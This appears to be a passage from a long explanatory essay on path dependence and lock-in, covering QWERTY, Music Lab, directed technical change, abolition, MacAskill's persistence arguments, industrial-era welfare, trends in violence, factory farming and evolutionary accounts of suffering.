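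QWERTY was also a very good solution to the original problem of jamming typebars. Neil Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often a typist copying *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would hit two neighbouring typebars in a row, which was likely to jam them. This would happen about once every 860 words with QWERTY, every 27 words with Dvorak's layout and every 14 words with an alphabetical one. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, therefore attribute the layout to clever design rather than historical accident.

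But a good reason for adopting QWERTY in 1873 doesn't explain why people still use it on machines without typebars. They still use it because trained typists are used to it, and Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's claim about who taught typing. The estimated loss from using QWERTY has shrunk, however. Studies that Liebowitz and Margolis trusted found that Dvorak had an advantage of between 2 and 6 per cent, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10. Either figure is probably too small to justify retraining everyone. QWERTY is therefore a fairly good example of a choice that outlasted its reasons, though it doesn't seem to have done much harm.

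### When could people have avoided the worse option?

Liebowitz and Margolis later made a more general objection, which Puffert explains using another of Arthur's examples. Each buyer of A gets a payoff of 10 plus 0.1 for every earlier sale of A, while each buyer of B gets 4 plus 0.3 for every earlier sale of B. Buyers who consider only their immediate payoff all choose A. The first hundred get 1,495 in total, but would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

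A firm that owned B could prevent this by paying early buyers to choose B. After 20 sales, B would be as good as A was at the start, and the payments by then would total only about 63. The firm could recover the money by charging more later. Liebowitz and Margolis thought that a bad outcome should count as a market failure only if someone could have foreseen it and fixed it for less than the fix was worth, and they doubted that anyone had found a real case of this.

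Their remedy needs an owner who knows that B will improve. Nobody had this knowledge when George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. He chose a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he was familiar with it from a mining tramway. A rival team had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and most engineers since then have favoured a broader gauge than Stephenson's. More than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge, because each new line had to connect with the old ones.

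Britain's small coal wagons come closer to an avoidable failure. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons would have saved about 56 per cent of operating costs. But the railways would have gained little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons. Many of these belonged to the collieries, and regulations required the railways to compensate the owners. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Replacing them then proved quite feasible, so property rules that people could change had kept them in use for decades.

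### Parallel worlds for pop songs

Historians have only one railway age to study, but the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts created several histories of the same market. In their Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, 14,341 people, most of them teenagers or young adults, visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

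Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Their choices showed how much this audience liked each song when nobody influenced anyone else, which served as a rough measure of quality. The experimenters randomly assigned the other visitors to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. The team ran the experiment twice, first with the songs arranged randomly and then with the songs in a list with the most popular at the top.

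Popular songs became more popular, and unpopular ones less so, when people could see what others had chosen. The hits also differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, came 26th out of 48 when people chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

Quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but one of the five best songs had only about a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five. If quality and success had been unrelated, the chance would have been about 10 per cent.

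In a later experiment with more than 12,000 people, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking partway through and presented it to visitors as real. Many bad songs then became truly popular for a while. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because they kept trying highly ranked songs they didn't like.

These experiments are the best direct evidence that social influence can make success unpredictable, because the worlds differed only by chance. They are less informative about laws or moral beliefs. A visitor could download a song in seconds for free and didn't need to pick the same one as anyone else. Much more is at stake when a country changes its laws on slavery, so people have more reason to think about the choice but also more reason to resist a change.

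### Why research follows earlier research

In Arthur's model, technologies improve automatically as they are used. The economist Daron Acemoglu and several co-authors have developed a theory of directed technical change that explains where improvements come from. Companies do research where they expect it to make money. A large market attracts research because the same invention can earn more there. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found in 2004 that a 1 per cent larger potential market for a type of drug led to at least 4 per cent more new drugs of that type entering the American market.

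In 2012, Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous applied the theory to clean and dirty technologies. An advance in either one makes later advances more valuable, because researchers build on what is already there. The more advanced technology usually has a larger market too. Working against this, goods made with the backward technology are scarcer and more expensive, so improving it can be profitable. If research is equally difficult in both, and we ignore progress made in the current period, the model implies roughly that

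profit from clean research / profit from dirty research = (A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here A_c and A_d are the productivity of clean and dirty technology, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, about one third, and ε measures how easily buyers can replace one kind of energy with the other. Suppose that clean technology is half as productive as dirty. If ε is 3, clean research earns 0.5^(4/3), or 40 per cent, as much as dirty research, so researchers work on dirty technology and widen its lead. If buyers need both kinds together and ε is 0.5, clean research earns 26 per cent more than dirty research, and clean technology catches up.

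A temporary policy can therefore have a permanent effect when clean and dirty technology are good substitutes. A subsidy that makes clean research worth 2.5 times as much would overcome the disadvantage in the example. If clean technology then improved by 2 per cent a year while dirty technology stood still, it would catch up in 35 years, and the market would favour clean research without further help. If the government waited ten years while dirty technology improved at the same rate, catching up would then take 45 years. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that the best policy combines research subsidies with a carbon tax, which reduces pollution in the meantime.

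Aghion and other colleagues tested the theory in 2016 using car-industry patents from 80 countries. When fuel prices were 10 per cent higher, companies filed about 10 per cent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and about 6 per cent fewer on combustion engines. Companies that had patented more clean technology in the past patented more of it later, and so did companies surrounded by other inventors of clean technology. The effect of a company's past is harder to interpret than the effect of prices, because a company might have had good battery engineers all along. Patents also differ greatly in value.

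Private profit leaves out several things that matter to society. An inventor doesn't pay for the pollution an engine causes, doesn't collect all the benefits that later inventors get from the work, and earns nothing from people who need a medicine but can't afford it. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu argued that such gaps might make the direction of research in energy, health care and automation substantially worse than it could be.

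However, the theory doesn't imply that research favors the worst technology. Profits depend partly on whether an invention is useful to buyers. Dirty energy attracted research because it was ahead, and clean energy would do the same if it got ahead. In 1900, American manufacturers made 1,575 electric cars and 936 that ran on petrol. Petrol cars had advantages, including longer range, so electric cars might have lost anyway. But if electric cars had won, later engineers would have had good reasons to keep improving batteries.

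### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Testing whether values can depend on early accidents in this way is much harder. The abolition of slavery is the most important case, because almost every large farming society before 1700 permitted some form of slavery and every country now bans it.

William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was far from inevitable. He drew on *Moral Capital* (2006) by the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. Dislike of slavery was already fairly common in eighteenth-century Britain, and Brown attributed the timing of its turn into a political campaign largely to the American Revolution. After losing the colonies, many Britons wanted to prove that their empire was morally respectable, and attacking the slave trade was one way to do so. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, slaveholders in Virginia and the Caribbean would have formed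 a much stronger bloc against abolition.

Slavery also wasn't dying out for economic reasons. Seymour Drescher showed in 1977 that the Caribbean plantations were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, contrary to Eric Williams's 1944 suggestion that Britain gave up slavery once it stopped being valuable. In 1860, nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States, and cotton was booming. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union later forced millions of people to work, so an industrial economy doesn't rule out forced labour.

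Accidents affected when Britain abolished its slave trade. In 1796 an abolition bill failed in the House of Commons by 74 votes to 70, reportedly while several of its supporters were at the opera. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, so the defeat delayed the change by eleven years but did not prevent it.

One reason to think abolition was likely is that enslaved people had a reason to oppose slavery in every society that practised it. In 1791 they began a revolution in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, which ended slavery there independently of British campaigners. Serfdom, a milder form of bondage, ended in Prussia, Austria and Russia under monarchs who had little in common with Quaker reformers. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, partly because defeat in the Crimean War had convinced its rulers that the country was backward. Literacy, cities and mass politics may also have made slavery harder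 to defend wherever they grew.

These cases weren't fully independent, because the people involved read many of the same books and watched what happened elsewhere. The revolution in France, for example, influenced the one in Saint-Domingue. Progress could also reverse, as it did when Napoleon restored slavery in other French colonies in 1802.

Much depends on how stable each situation would have been. Suppose a society with slavery had a 20 per cent chance of abolishing it in each generation. If abolition always lasted, slavery would have an 89 per cent chance of being gone after ten generations, even though nobody could predict the date. If slavery also had a 10 per cent chance of returning in each generation after abolition, the figure would be 65 per cent and would level off at about two-thirds. If early abolitions made others more likely, as British pressure on Brazil and other countries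 did, the first few could matter as much as the first few draws from Pólya's urn.

The probabilities in this example are invented, and no one knows the real ones. The repeated revolts and the end of serfdom make it fairly likely that large-scale legal slavery would have ended in many industrial societies. They are much weaker evidence that all countries would have banned it, or that nearly everyone would have come to see it as a terrible wrong.

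### Could some values become permanent?

Even abolition might not last forever, but MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that some events this century could have effects that last about as long as civilisation does. He is answering a common objection to trying to influence the distant future, which is that the effects of anything we do now will eventually disappear. Society could keep changing after such an event. For example, a contest between two great powers might permanently affect which futures were likely, even if the winner's government later changed completely.

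The essay argues that human extinction may be less of an exception than people who make this objection often assume. MacAskill gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he thinks aliens would have about a 50 per cent chance of one day settling this part of space. On those figures, human extinction would leave this part of space empty only about a quarter of the time, so it would mostly affect who lived there.

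The long record of change is some evidence against permanence, since rulers have tried to entrench their beliefs many times. Among the essay's own examples are Mary I of England, whose Catholic restoration ended with her death after five years, and the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia for less than four. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. He thinks that values have kept changing for specific reasons that technology could remove:

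- **Death and new generations.** Rulers die, and their successors want something else. People who could live indefinitely, or copy their minds onto computers, could stay in power. Parents and companies might also be able to choose the values of the children or machines they created.
- **Changes of mind.** People might gain the ability to edit their own beliefs. A zealot could then make his faith immune to evidence, and could also make himself want to keep it that way.
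- **Unreliable institutions.** Officials reinterpret or ignore old laws. A government could instead train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions hadn't drifted.
- **Outside disruption.** Inventions, rebellions and foreign rivals bring down governments. A world power or singleton would have no foreign rivals, and inventions would stop causing upheaval once people had discovered nearly everything important. If star systems were easy to defend, whoever claimed them first could keep them even without a world power.

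These changes needn't all arrive at once. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risks fall. If the government had a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each period, it would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving the first ten, which would take 10,230 years. But it would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk started at 5 per cent and halved each period, the government would have about a 90 per cent chance of never falling.

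The argument relies heavily on AI systems that can do nearly everything people can. MacAskill cites forecasts from 2025 that gave a 77 per cent chance of such systems by 2045. The systems would also have to follow their instructions reliably for an extremely long time, under conditions their makers never imagined. For example, the person who wrote a constitution might not know how to apply it to a world of computer minds, and reloading a perfect copy of that person wouldn't solve the problem.

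Distance could be another obstacle. One reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, doubted that a single culture could last across many star systems, because messages between them would take years or much longer. Settlers could carry exact copies of the same values, so slow messages alone wouldn't make those values diverge, but continued learning and adapting to different circumstances might. The starting values could still affect the outcome, but their effect would be much harder to predict.

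This matters because anyone who wants to improve the distant future has to know which events would make it better, not only which would have lasting effects. Forethought suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have had a lasting influence, if a future world order adopts the liberal values in their constitution. Yet that constitution also protected slavery and prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. An observer in 1787 could not easily have known which of these features would last.

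MacAskill says he isn't confident that any of the events he describes will happen. He estimates that the expected spread in how good the future might be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, as is his estimate of how much of its potential value the future will achieve. The mechanisms make permanence more plausible than it would seem from history alone, but none has been tried.

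### A wider range of futures

Path dependence allows several outcomes where there might have been only one, but it does not favour the worse option. Pólya's urn is as likely to end up mostly red as mostly blue, and in both Arthur's model and Music Lab the better option had an advantage.

Whether early accidents make the future better or worse depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose an accident decides between a future worth 0 and one worth 60, with equal chances, so the average is 30. That is better than if competition would otherwise have driven every society to a future worth 20, but worse than if people would otherwise have deliberately chosen the one worth 60. Someone who cares mostly about avoiding the worst outcome might still prefer a certain 20. If only a few possible futures are very good, an accident probably won't lead to one of them, but it could still lead to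 a future much better than the present.

Lock-in makes results matter more because it prevents both good and bad ones from changing. If the rulers of 1750 had been able to make their values permanent, they would probably have preserved slavery. People who suspect that their own age is making equally serious mistakes have a strong reason to keep later change possible, while those who expect values to get worse over time have a reason to prevent it.

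## What the record shows about welfare since industrialisation

Deciding whether to keep later change possible or prevent it requires some idea of how well change has gone so far, and industrialisation is the best-documented case. Since about 1800, people have come to live much longer, and a much smaller share of them are very poor. But they have also built farms that hold tens of billions of animals at any one time, most in close confinement.

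### Longer and richer lives

For most of history, about half of all children died before they were 15. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) collects estimates from parish registers, government statistics and skeletons, and they are surprisingly similar: 40 per cent in Sweden between 1750 and 1780, about half in Bavaria, and an average of 49 per cent across 17 hunter-gatherer societies. The share was one in four in 1950 and is now about 4 per cent. It has fallen in every country.

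The old estimates come from scattered places, and small bones decay quickly, so the true rates may have been higher. They can't have been much lower, because couples usually had more than four children, yet the world's population grew by only about 0.04 per cent a year before 1700. If couples have four children on average and the population isn't growing, about two of the four must die before having children themselves.

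Our World in Data estimates that 43 per cent of children died before the age of five in 1800, 22.5 per cent in 1950 and 4.5 per cent in 2015. The 1800 figure is rougher than recent ones. According to Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* (2026), the UN's estimates go back only to 1932, and only for some countries. UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024. Annual deaths have more than halved since 2000, though the decline has slowed since 2015.

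The historian James Riley estimated that world life expectancy at birth was about 29 years in 1800, and the United Nations now puts it at about 73. Deaths in early childhood can pull this average far below the age that most adults reach. If half of all newborns died at 3 and the other half at 55, the average would be 29. DeLong's *How Much Wealthier Are We Today than Our Counterparts of the Past* quotes estimates of about 25 years for India in 1800 and 70 today, compared with 40 and 78 for the United States. The Indian figure for 1800 is little better than an informed guess.

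These gains took time. In 1841 the English statistician William Farr put life expectancy at 45 years in mostly rural Surrey and 26 in Liverpool, so people who moved to the early industrial cities often died younger.

Extreme poverty has fallen too. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler 2026) estimates that the share of people living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices, fell from about 60 per cent in 1950 to about 10 per cent now. The number of people in extreme poverty took longer to fall because the population was growing. The 60 per cent estimate implies about 1.5 billion people in 1950, and the World Bank puts the number at about 2.3 billion in 1990 and 811 million in 2026.

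Poverty figures depend heavily on definitions. bne IntelliNews' *Extreme poverty falling steadily* (2025) reports that the World Bank added 125 million people to the total when it raised its poverty line from $2.15 to $3 a day in June 2025. Mahler's figures for the early decades are also partly extrapolated from economic growth, because few countries ran surveys. Poverty before then is even harder to measure. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel argued in 2023 that colonial rule pushed many people below subsistence, so extreme poverty around 1900 may not have been humanity's normal condition.

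Better health and higher incomes don't guarantee happiness. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, points out that Americans' reported happiness in a long-running survey has changed little since 1972. But a survey of living people doesn't measure the large benefit to the many who would otherwise have died as children.

### Technology or institutions?

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared incomes and life expectancies across countries in the 1930s and the 1960s. People lived considerably longer in the 1960s than people in countries with the same income had in the 1930s. He concluded that between 75 and 90 per cent of the rise in life expectancy came from factors other than income growth, such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides. A 2024 study led by the World Health Organization attributed about 40 per cent of the fall in infant mortality since 1974 to vaccination.

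Such estimates can change a lot when researchers recheck them. David Cutler and Grant Miller calculated in 2005 that clean water explained three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson and colleagues re-examined the question in 2022 and found that water filtration had reduced infant mortality by only about 11 per cent.

Preston's figure reflects the contribution of institutions as well as technology, because governments had to pay for the vaccines and send people to deliver them. Suppose a vaccine would save ten children in a district, but only if there is a clinic to give it. All ten die if either is missing, so either could be given full credit for saving them. Any division of those ten lives between technology and institutions therefore depends on an arbitrary rule.

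There is no accepted estimate of how much of the fall in poverty is due to technology and how much to institutions either. Mahler attributes much of the decline to spells of rapid growth in countries such as China and South Korea. China's growth accelerated after its government changed the economic rules in 1978, and much of the technology it then adopted had existed abroad for decades. Institutions also help explain which countries have missed out. Of the 43 countries not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10 per cent by 2050, Mahler finds that 33 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. It seems that technology made the gains possible and institutions largely determined who got them and when.

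### Has violence declined?

The fall in child mortality is too large and widespread to be explained by chance. Trends in violence are harder to judge. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence had declined over the long run, and he credited states, trade, literacy and reason. In Scientific American's *The Decline of Violence*, he put violent deaths at about 500 per 100,000 people a year in societies without states, about 50 in the Middle Ages and between 6 and 8 today.

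European homicide rates fell from about 40 per 100,000 people in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth. This decline is well established because records from several countries show it, and because murders are mostly separate events that each add little to the total, so chance variation averages out over a country and a decade.

GiveWell (2015) concludes that mass atrocities have offset much of the fall in everyday violence, though probably not all of it. Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* calculates that the two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao alone killed about 50 people per 100,000 a year, averaged over the whole twentieth century. That is as high as Pinker's figure for the Middle Ages. His figure of 6 to 8 comes from a period without any such catastrophe.

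Researchers also disagree about whether to use rates at all. A band of 100 people can easily lose five in one raid, but a country of 100 million would need an enormous war to lose five million. The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt therefore object that deaths per 100,000 make large societies look more peaceful than they are, according to the Scientific American article *Steven Pinker*. This is a good objection if the question is how aggressive people are. For welfare, however, each person's risk of a violent death matters whatever the reason for its decline.

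**The objection from heavy tails.** Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. For the larger ones, they found that the chance of a conflict killing more than *x* people falls roughly as

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−1/ξ), with ξ ≈ 1.5

A conflict ten times as deadly is therefore about a fifth as common. Because frequency falls so slowly as deaths rise, the average would be infinite if deaths had no upper limit. But no war can kill more people than there are, so Cirillo and Taleb used that limit to calculate a finite average. For large conflicts, scaled to today's population, it was about 37 million deaths, whereas a simple average of past conflicts gave about 18 million. Most samples of history are too short to include the worst wars, so they make war look less deadly than it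 is.

On average, 93 years passed between conflicts that killed at least five million people. If these came at random, the chance of going sixty years without one would be about 52 per cent. Scaling past deaths up to today's population shortens the average gap to 35 years, but the chance is still about 18 per cent. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data are evidence neither for nor against a real change. Ancient death tolls are often little more than guesses, but the pattern barely changed when Cirillo and Taleb varied the estimates or randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts.

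The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), used a shorter but more reliable record of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

Clauset then simulated a world in which the risk never changed. He kept the years in which the wars began but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories, some period was at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. About 11 per cent contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939.

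The 62 per cent is high partly because the quiet period could fall anywhere in the record. If 24 large wars are spread at random over 181 years, a 64-year period chosen in advance should contain about 8.5 of them, and the chance of five or fewer is about 10 per cent. That is still too high to rule out luck.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, extended the simulation into the future and found that large wars would have to remain as rare as they had been since 1940 for another 100 to 140 years before the pattern became statistically significant. Since his data end in 2003, this means between about 2100 and 2145. He told Nautilus that a model with information about who fought and why might shorten that period.

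His result doesn't prove that the risk of large wars stayed the same. Their rate halved after 1939. If the underlying risk halved too, that was an enormous benefit, but his test would still take more than a century to detect it. Five large wars in 64 years are five to six times as likely if the risk halved in 1940 as if it stayed the same. This is moderate evidence of a change, although people chose the date after seeing the data.

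*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) uses methods designed to detect sudden changes in heavy-tailed data, and finds them around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. Both world wars fall between the 1910 and 1950 changes. This pattern is consistent with a lasting move towards peace after 1950, but also with a return to normal after four unusually deadly decades.

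Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted eight conflicts between states in 2025 and 65 conflicts involving states overall, both the highest since its records began in 1946. It put deaths from organised violence at about 244,600, while *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) gives more than 255,000. Either figure is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people, far below the twentieth-century average. Because the distribution of war deaths has such a heavy tail, neither the record number of conflicts nor the lower death rate is much evidence about the chance of another world war.

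### The growth of animal farming

People slaughtered 68 billion land animals in 2012, according to an estimate cited by Baum and colleagues. The number is now more than 80 billion a year, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. About 75 billion of those are chickens, up from fewer than 7 billion in 1961. Fish are harder to count because governments record them by weight. Alison Mood and colleagues converted the weights into numbers and estimated that farms killed 124 billion fish in 2019 (range 78 to 171 billion), about nine times as many as in 1990.

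Technology changed these animals' lives as well as their number. Chickens need sunlight to make vitamin D, but from the 1920s farmers could add the vitamin to feed and keep flocks indoors all year. Around 1950 researchers discovered that small doses of antibiotics made chicks grow faster, and the drugs also helped control disease in crowded sheds. Cages then saved labour and space, with each hen in a conventional battery cage having less floor area than a sheet of typing paper.

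Breeding changed the animals themselves. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens of breeds preserved from 1957 and 1978 beside a commercial breed from 2005, all on the same feed. At eight weeks the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms, the 1978 birds 1.8 and the 2005 birds 4.2. Many modern birds struggle to carry this weight. When Toby Knowles and colleagues examined 51,000 British chickens near slaughter age, about 28 per cent walked badly and 3 per cent could hardly walk. Farmed fish have problems too. In 2023 about one in six of Norway's farmed salmon died in sea cages before slaughter.

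Some of the changes helped animals. Indoor housing protects flocks from foxes and cold winters, and vaccines protect against disease. But a farmer who gives each hen twice the space has higher costs and must sell at the same price as everyone else, unless customers will pay more. The number of American farms with pigs fell from over a million in the 1960s to about 60,000 as large indoor operations replaced small ones. This is ordinary selection by competition, and few of the shoppers who paid for the products would say they wanted lame chickens. Laws can limit this selection. The European Union banned conventional battery cages from 2012, though the ban didn't address how fast chickens grow.

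### How much would the animals have to count?

Anthis calls factory farming and the suffering of wild animals the two largest sources of harm today. Whether the harm from factory farming outweighs the gains in human welfare depends on how much each animal's experience counts.

Suppose an average year of human life now has a value of +1, so 8.3 billion people add 8.3 billion units a year. Farms hold roughly 34 billion land animals at a time, and the Sentience Institute, which Anthis co-founded, has estimated that about three-quarters of them, or 25 billion, are in factory farms. If farmed fish live for about a year, about 120 billion of them are alive at a time. Let a year in such a farm be *w* times as bad as a human year is good. If we count only humans and land animals, total welfare is zero when *w* is 8.3/25, or 0.33. If we also count fish, it is zero when *w* is 8.3/145, or about 0.06.

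| Basis for the weight | Weight of a land animal | Weight of a fish | Total harm, in billions of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to a person | 1 | 1 | 145 |
| Estimated capacity for welfare | 0.33 | 0.07 | 17 |
| Balance with human welfare | 0.06 | 0.06 | 8.3 |
| Number of neurons | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

If the animals count as much as humans, their suffering outweighs human welfare about 17 times over, and industrialisation looks like a disaster. The second row uses 2023 estimates by the research group Rethink Priorities of how strongly different species can probably feel, and applies the chicken figure to all land animals. On those estimates, the animals' suffering is still twice total human welfare. The two would balance if the animals' lives were half as bad, relative to their capacity to feel, as human lives are good. But the range for chickens ran from 0.002 to 0.87, which is wide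 enough to support either conclusion. If animals are weighted by their number of neurons, their suffering barely reduces the human gains, though nobody has shown that suffering is proportional to neurons.

The table compares present totals, not the change since 1800. If we assume that the lives of people now alive would otherwise have been half as good, and count only the improvement, the human total falls to about 4.2 billion and the balancing weight for all the animals halves to 0.03.

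The calculation also assumes that the average factory-farmed animal has a life worse than no life. This is plausible for caged hens and fast-growing chickens, less clear for many cattle, and very uncertain for fish. Farms have also displaced wild animals. If most wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment, as Anthis suggests, destroying their habitat might count in favour of industrialisation. Someone who cares only about human beings can ignore all of this, but someone who counts a chicken's welfare even a third as much as a person's can't call the last two centuries a clear success.

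### Why the past may be a poor guide

Industrialisation began only once, so its results may depend on accidents. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, less than a year before the Second World War began in Europe. If they had discovered it five years earlier, several countries might have fought that war with atomic bombs. The fall in child mortality is less likely to have depended on accidents, since it happened under democracies, monarchies and communist governments, although they all used much the same medicine.

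Survivorship bias also makes the industrial era look safer than it was, as it does with the record of evolution and of past inventions. Even if the era had carried a one in three chance of a nuclear war that ended civilisation, statisticians in a world that avoided the war would find the same steady gains. On a smaller scale, the data are biased towards populations that survived. Sweden has had a statistical office since 1749, but nobody kept such records for the Aboriginal Tasmanians, most of whom died within a few decades of British settlement.

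Robin Hanson gives another reason for caution in *This is the Dream Time*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that the present is a brief exception between two very long eras in which people live near subsistence and most of their behaviour helps them survive. Growth has made us so rich that we can hold false beliefs and unhelpful values with little harm to ourselves. Like Assadi, he expects growth to run out and incomes to fall back towards subsistence, unless a central power restrains the fastest-breeding groups.

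Fifteen years later, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had noticed cultural variety and selection weakening, but had missed that cultures were changing faster internally. His forecast has the same weakness as the other arguments from high birth rates, because groups that have many children now may not continue to.

If Hanson is right, even the fall in child mortality might not last, however much medical knowledge people kept. In a population that can't grow, only about two of each couple's children, on average, can go on to have children themselves. If couples went back to having five, the other three would have to die young or stay childless. Hanson nevertheless thinks that his distant descendants would be basically happy, so the end of the Dream Time need not be a catastrophe by his standards.

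During this period, people did well where competitive pressure on them eased, as in rich societies that could afford pensions and long childhoods. Animals did badly where their owners still faced intense pressure, as the firms that bred and housed chickens did when they competed over fractions of a penny per bird. This fits Hanson's view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people used their new powers mostly for themselves.

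## What each kind of change implies for future suffering

Since people have used their new powers mostly for themselves, future suffering depends heavily on how many beings can suffer but have no power. A future with much more suffering than the present could still be better overall if happiness grew even faster and can make up for suffering. Someone who thinks that preventing suffering matters most would call the same future worse.

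### Evolution and the balance of pain and pleasure

Wild animals are the best evidence of what selection does to beings that can feel. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a field to study the welfare of living things, which he defined as enjoyment minus suffering. He asked which species are capable of welfare, whether their welfare is positive or negative, and whether anyone could greatly increase it. He concluded that their suffering probably exceeds their enjoyment.

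One of his reasons was that most animals die young. A frog may lay thousands of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of each pair's young survive to breed. Many of the others starve or get eaten soon after hatching, and if those short lives are bad, then most animal lives are bad.

His other argument treated feelings as rewards and punishments that cost something to produce. An animal that feels pleasure when it succeeds in reproducing and pain when it fails will try harder, so evolution favours a large gap between the two. But strong feelings use energy or distract the animal, and each extra unit of cost adds less feeling than the last. If *n* animals fail for every one that succeeds, the cost of pain arises *n* times as often as the cost of pleasure. The best arrangement for the genes is then

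S′(C_S) = n E′(C_E)

Here E and S are the intensities of enjoyment and suffering, C_E and C_S are their costs, and a prime marks the extra feeling from one more unit of cost. When failure is common, evolution makes each failure less painful. Ng argued that this reduction could never make up for the larger number of failures, and he called the result the Buddhist Premise.

This was an error, which Ng later helped to correct. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, showed that the balance depends on how quickly the extra feeling tails off. Suppose the intensity of each feeling equals its cost raised to the power *k*, and eight animals fail for every one that succeeds:

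| *k* | Extra feeling from doubling the cost | Enjoyment per success ÷ suffering per failure | Total suffering ÷ total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 19% | 2 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 41% | 8 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 68% | 512 | 1/64 |

Suffering is sure to exceed enjoyment only if the square of the intensity also rises more and more slowly as cost increases. On these curves, that means *k* is below 1/2. Biologists have no evidence about whether it is.

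Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, by loose analogy with perception. People notice the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres about as easily as the difference between lines of 100 and 110. With nine failures per success and a budget of 1 unit of cost per animal, total enjoyment is 2.3 and total suffering is 0.9. With a budget of 2 units, enjoyment is 2.7 and suffering is 4.6. If a larger budget represents more intense experience, animals that feel more would be more likely to suffer on balance, but Groff and Ng warn that this reading of the budget is uncertain.

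In a talk with the same title, Groff stressed that the correction does not affect the argument from early death. But that argument assumes that an early death usually means a bad life, which nobody has shown. The model's link between failure and suffering is also doubtful for some species. Michelle Graham, who responded to the talk, pointed out that most ants never reproduce, so an ant's failure to do so tells us little about its welfare. She added that evolution seldom produces the best design. Human back problems are one example.

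We therefore can't use Ng's model to determine whether nature contains more suffering than enjoyment, and it is even less informative about minds that engineers might build. It does suggest a reason why selection would produce a good deal of both suffering and enjoyment in any creature that learns from reward and punishment.

### Life in a fully competitive world

If competition eliminated consciousness, as in Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, nobody would be left to suffer. The victims would be the conscious people who lost their livelihoods during the transition. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering might consider this one of the better futures, but most other people would consider it a catastrophe because nobody would be happy either.

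Tomasik is less confident that the suffering would disappear. He thinks pain appeared together with learning, as a change in an animal's mind that makes it avoid whatever just hurt it. If suffering is an important part of learning quickly, the workers in a competitive economy might suffer because they have to do so. If competition also eroded concern for the powerless, as he thinks likely, the minds and animals with nothing to trade would be worst off.

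Robin Hanson expects the inhabitants of such a world to be poor but to have lives worth living. Most people who have ever lived were close to subsistence, and most of them seem to have wanted to go on living. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of copied human minds who work most of the time and earn barely enough to keep running, yet mostly find their lives worthwhile. A subsistence wage doesn't determine how workers feel. Much of the misery of past poverty came from hunger and disease, which a mind running on a computer wouldn't have.

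The desire to go on living is weaker evidence that a life is good than it seems, though. Evolution would give animals a strong drive to survive even if their lives were bad, because those without it would leave fewer descendants. Hanson's workers would also descend from minds that employers chose to copy, and an employer wants a mind that works hard, whether or not it is happy.

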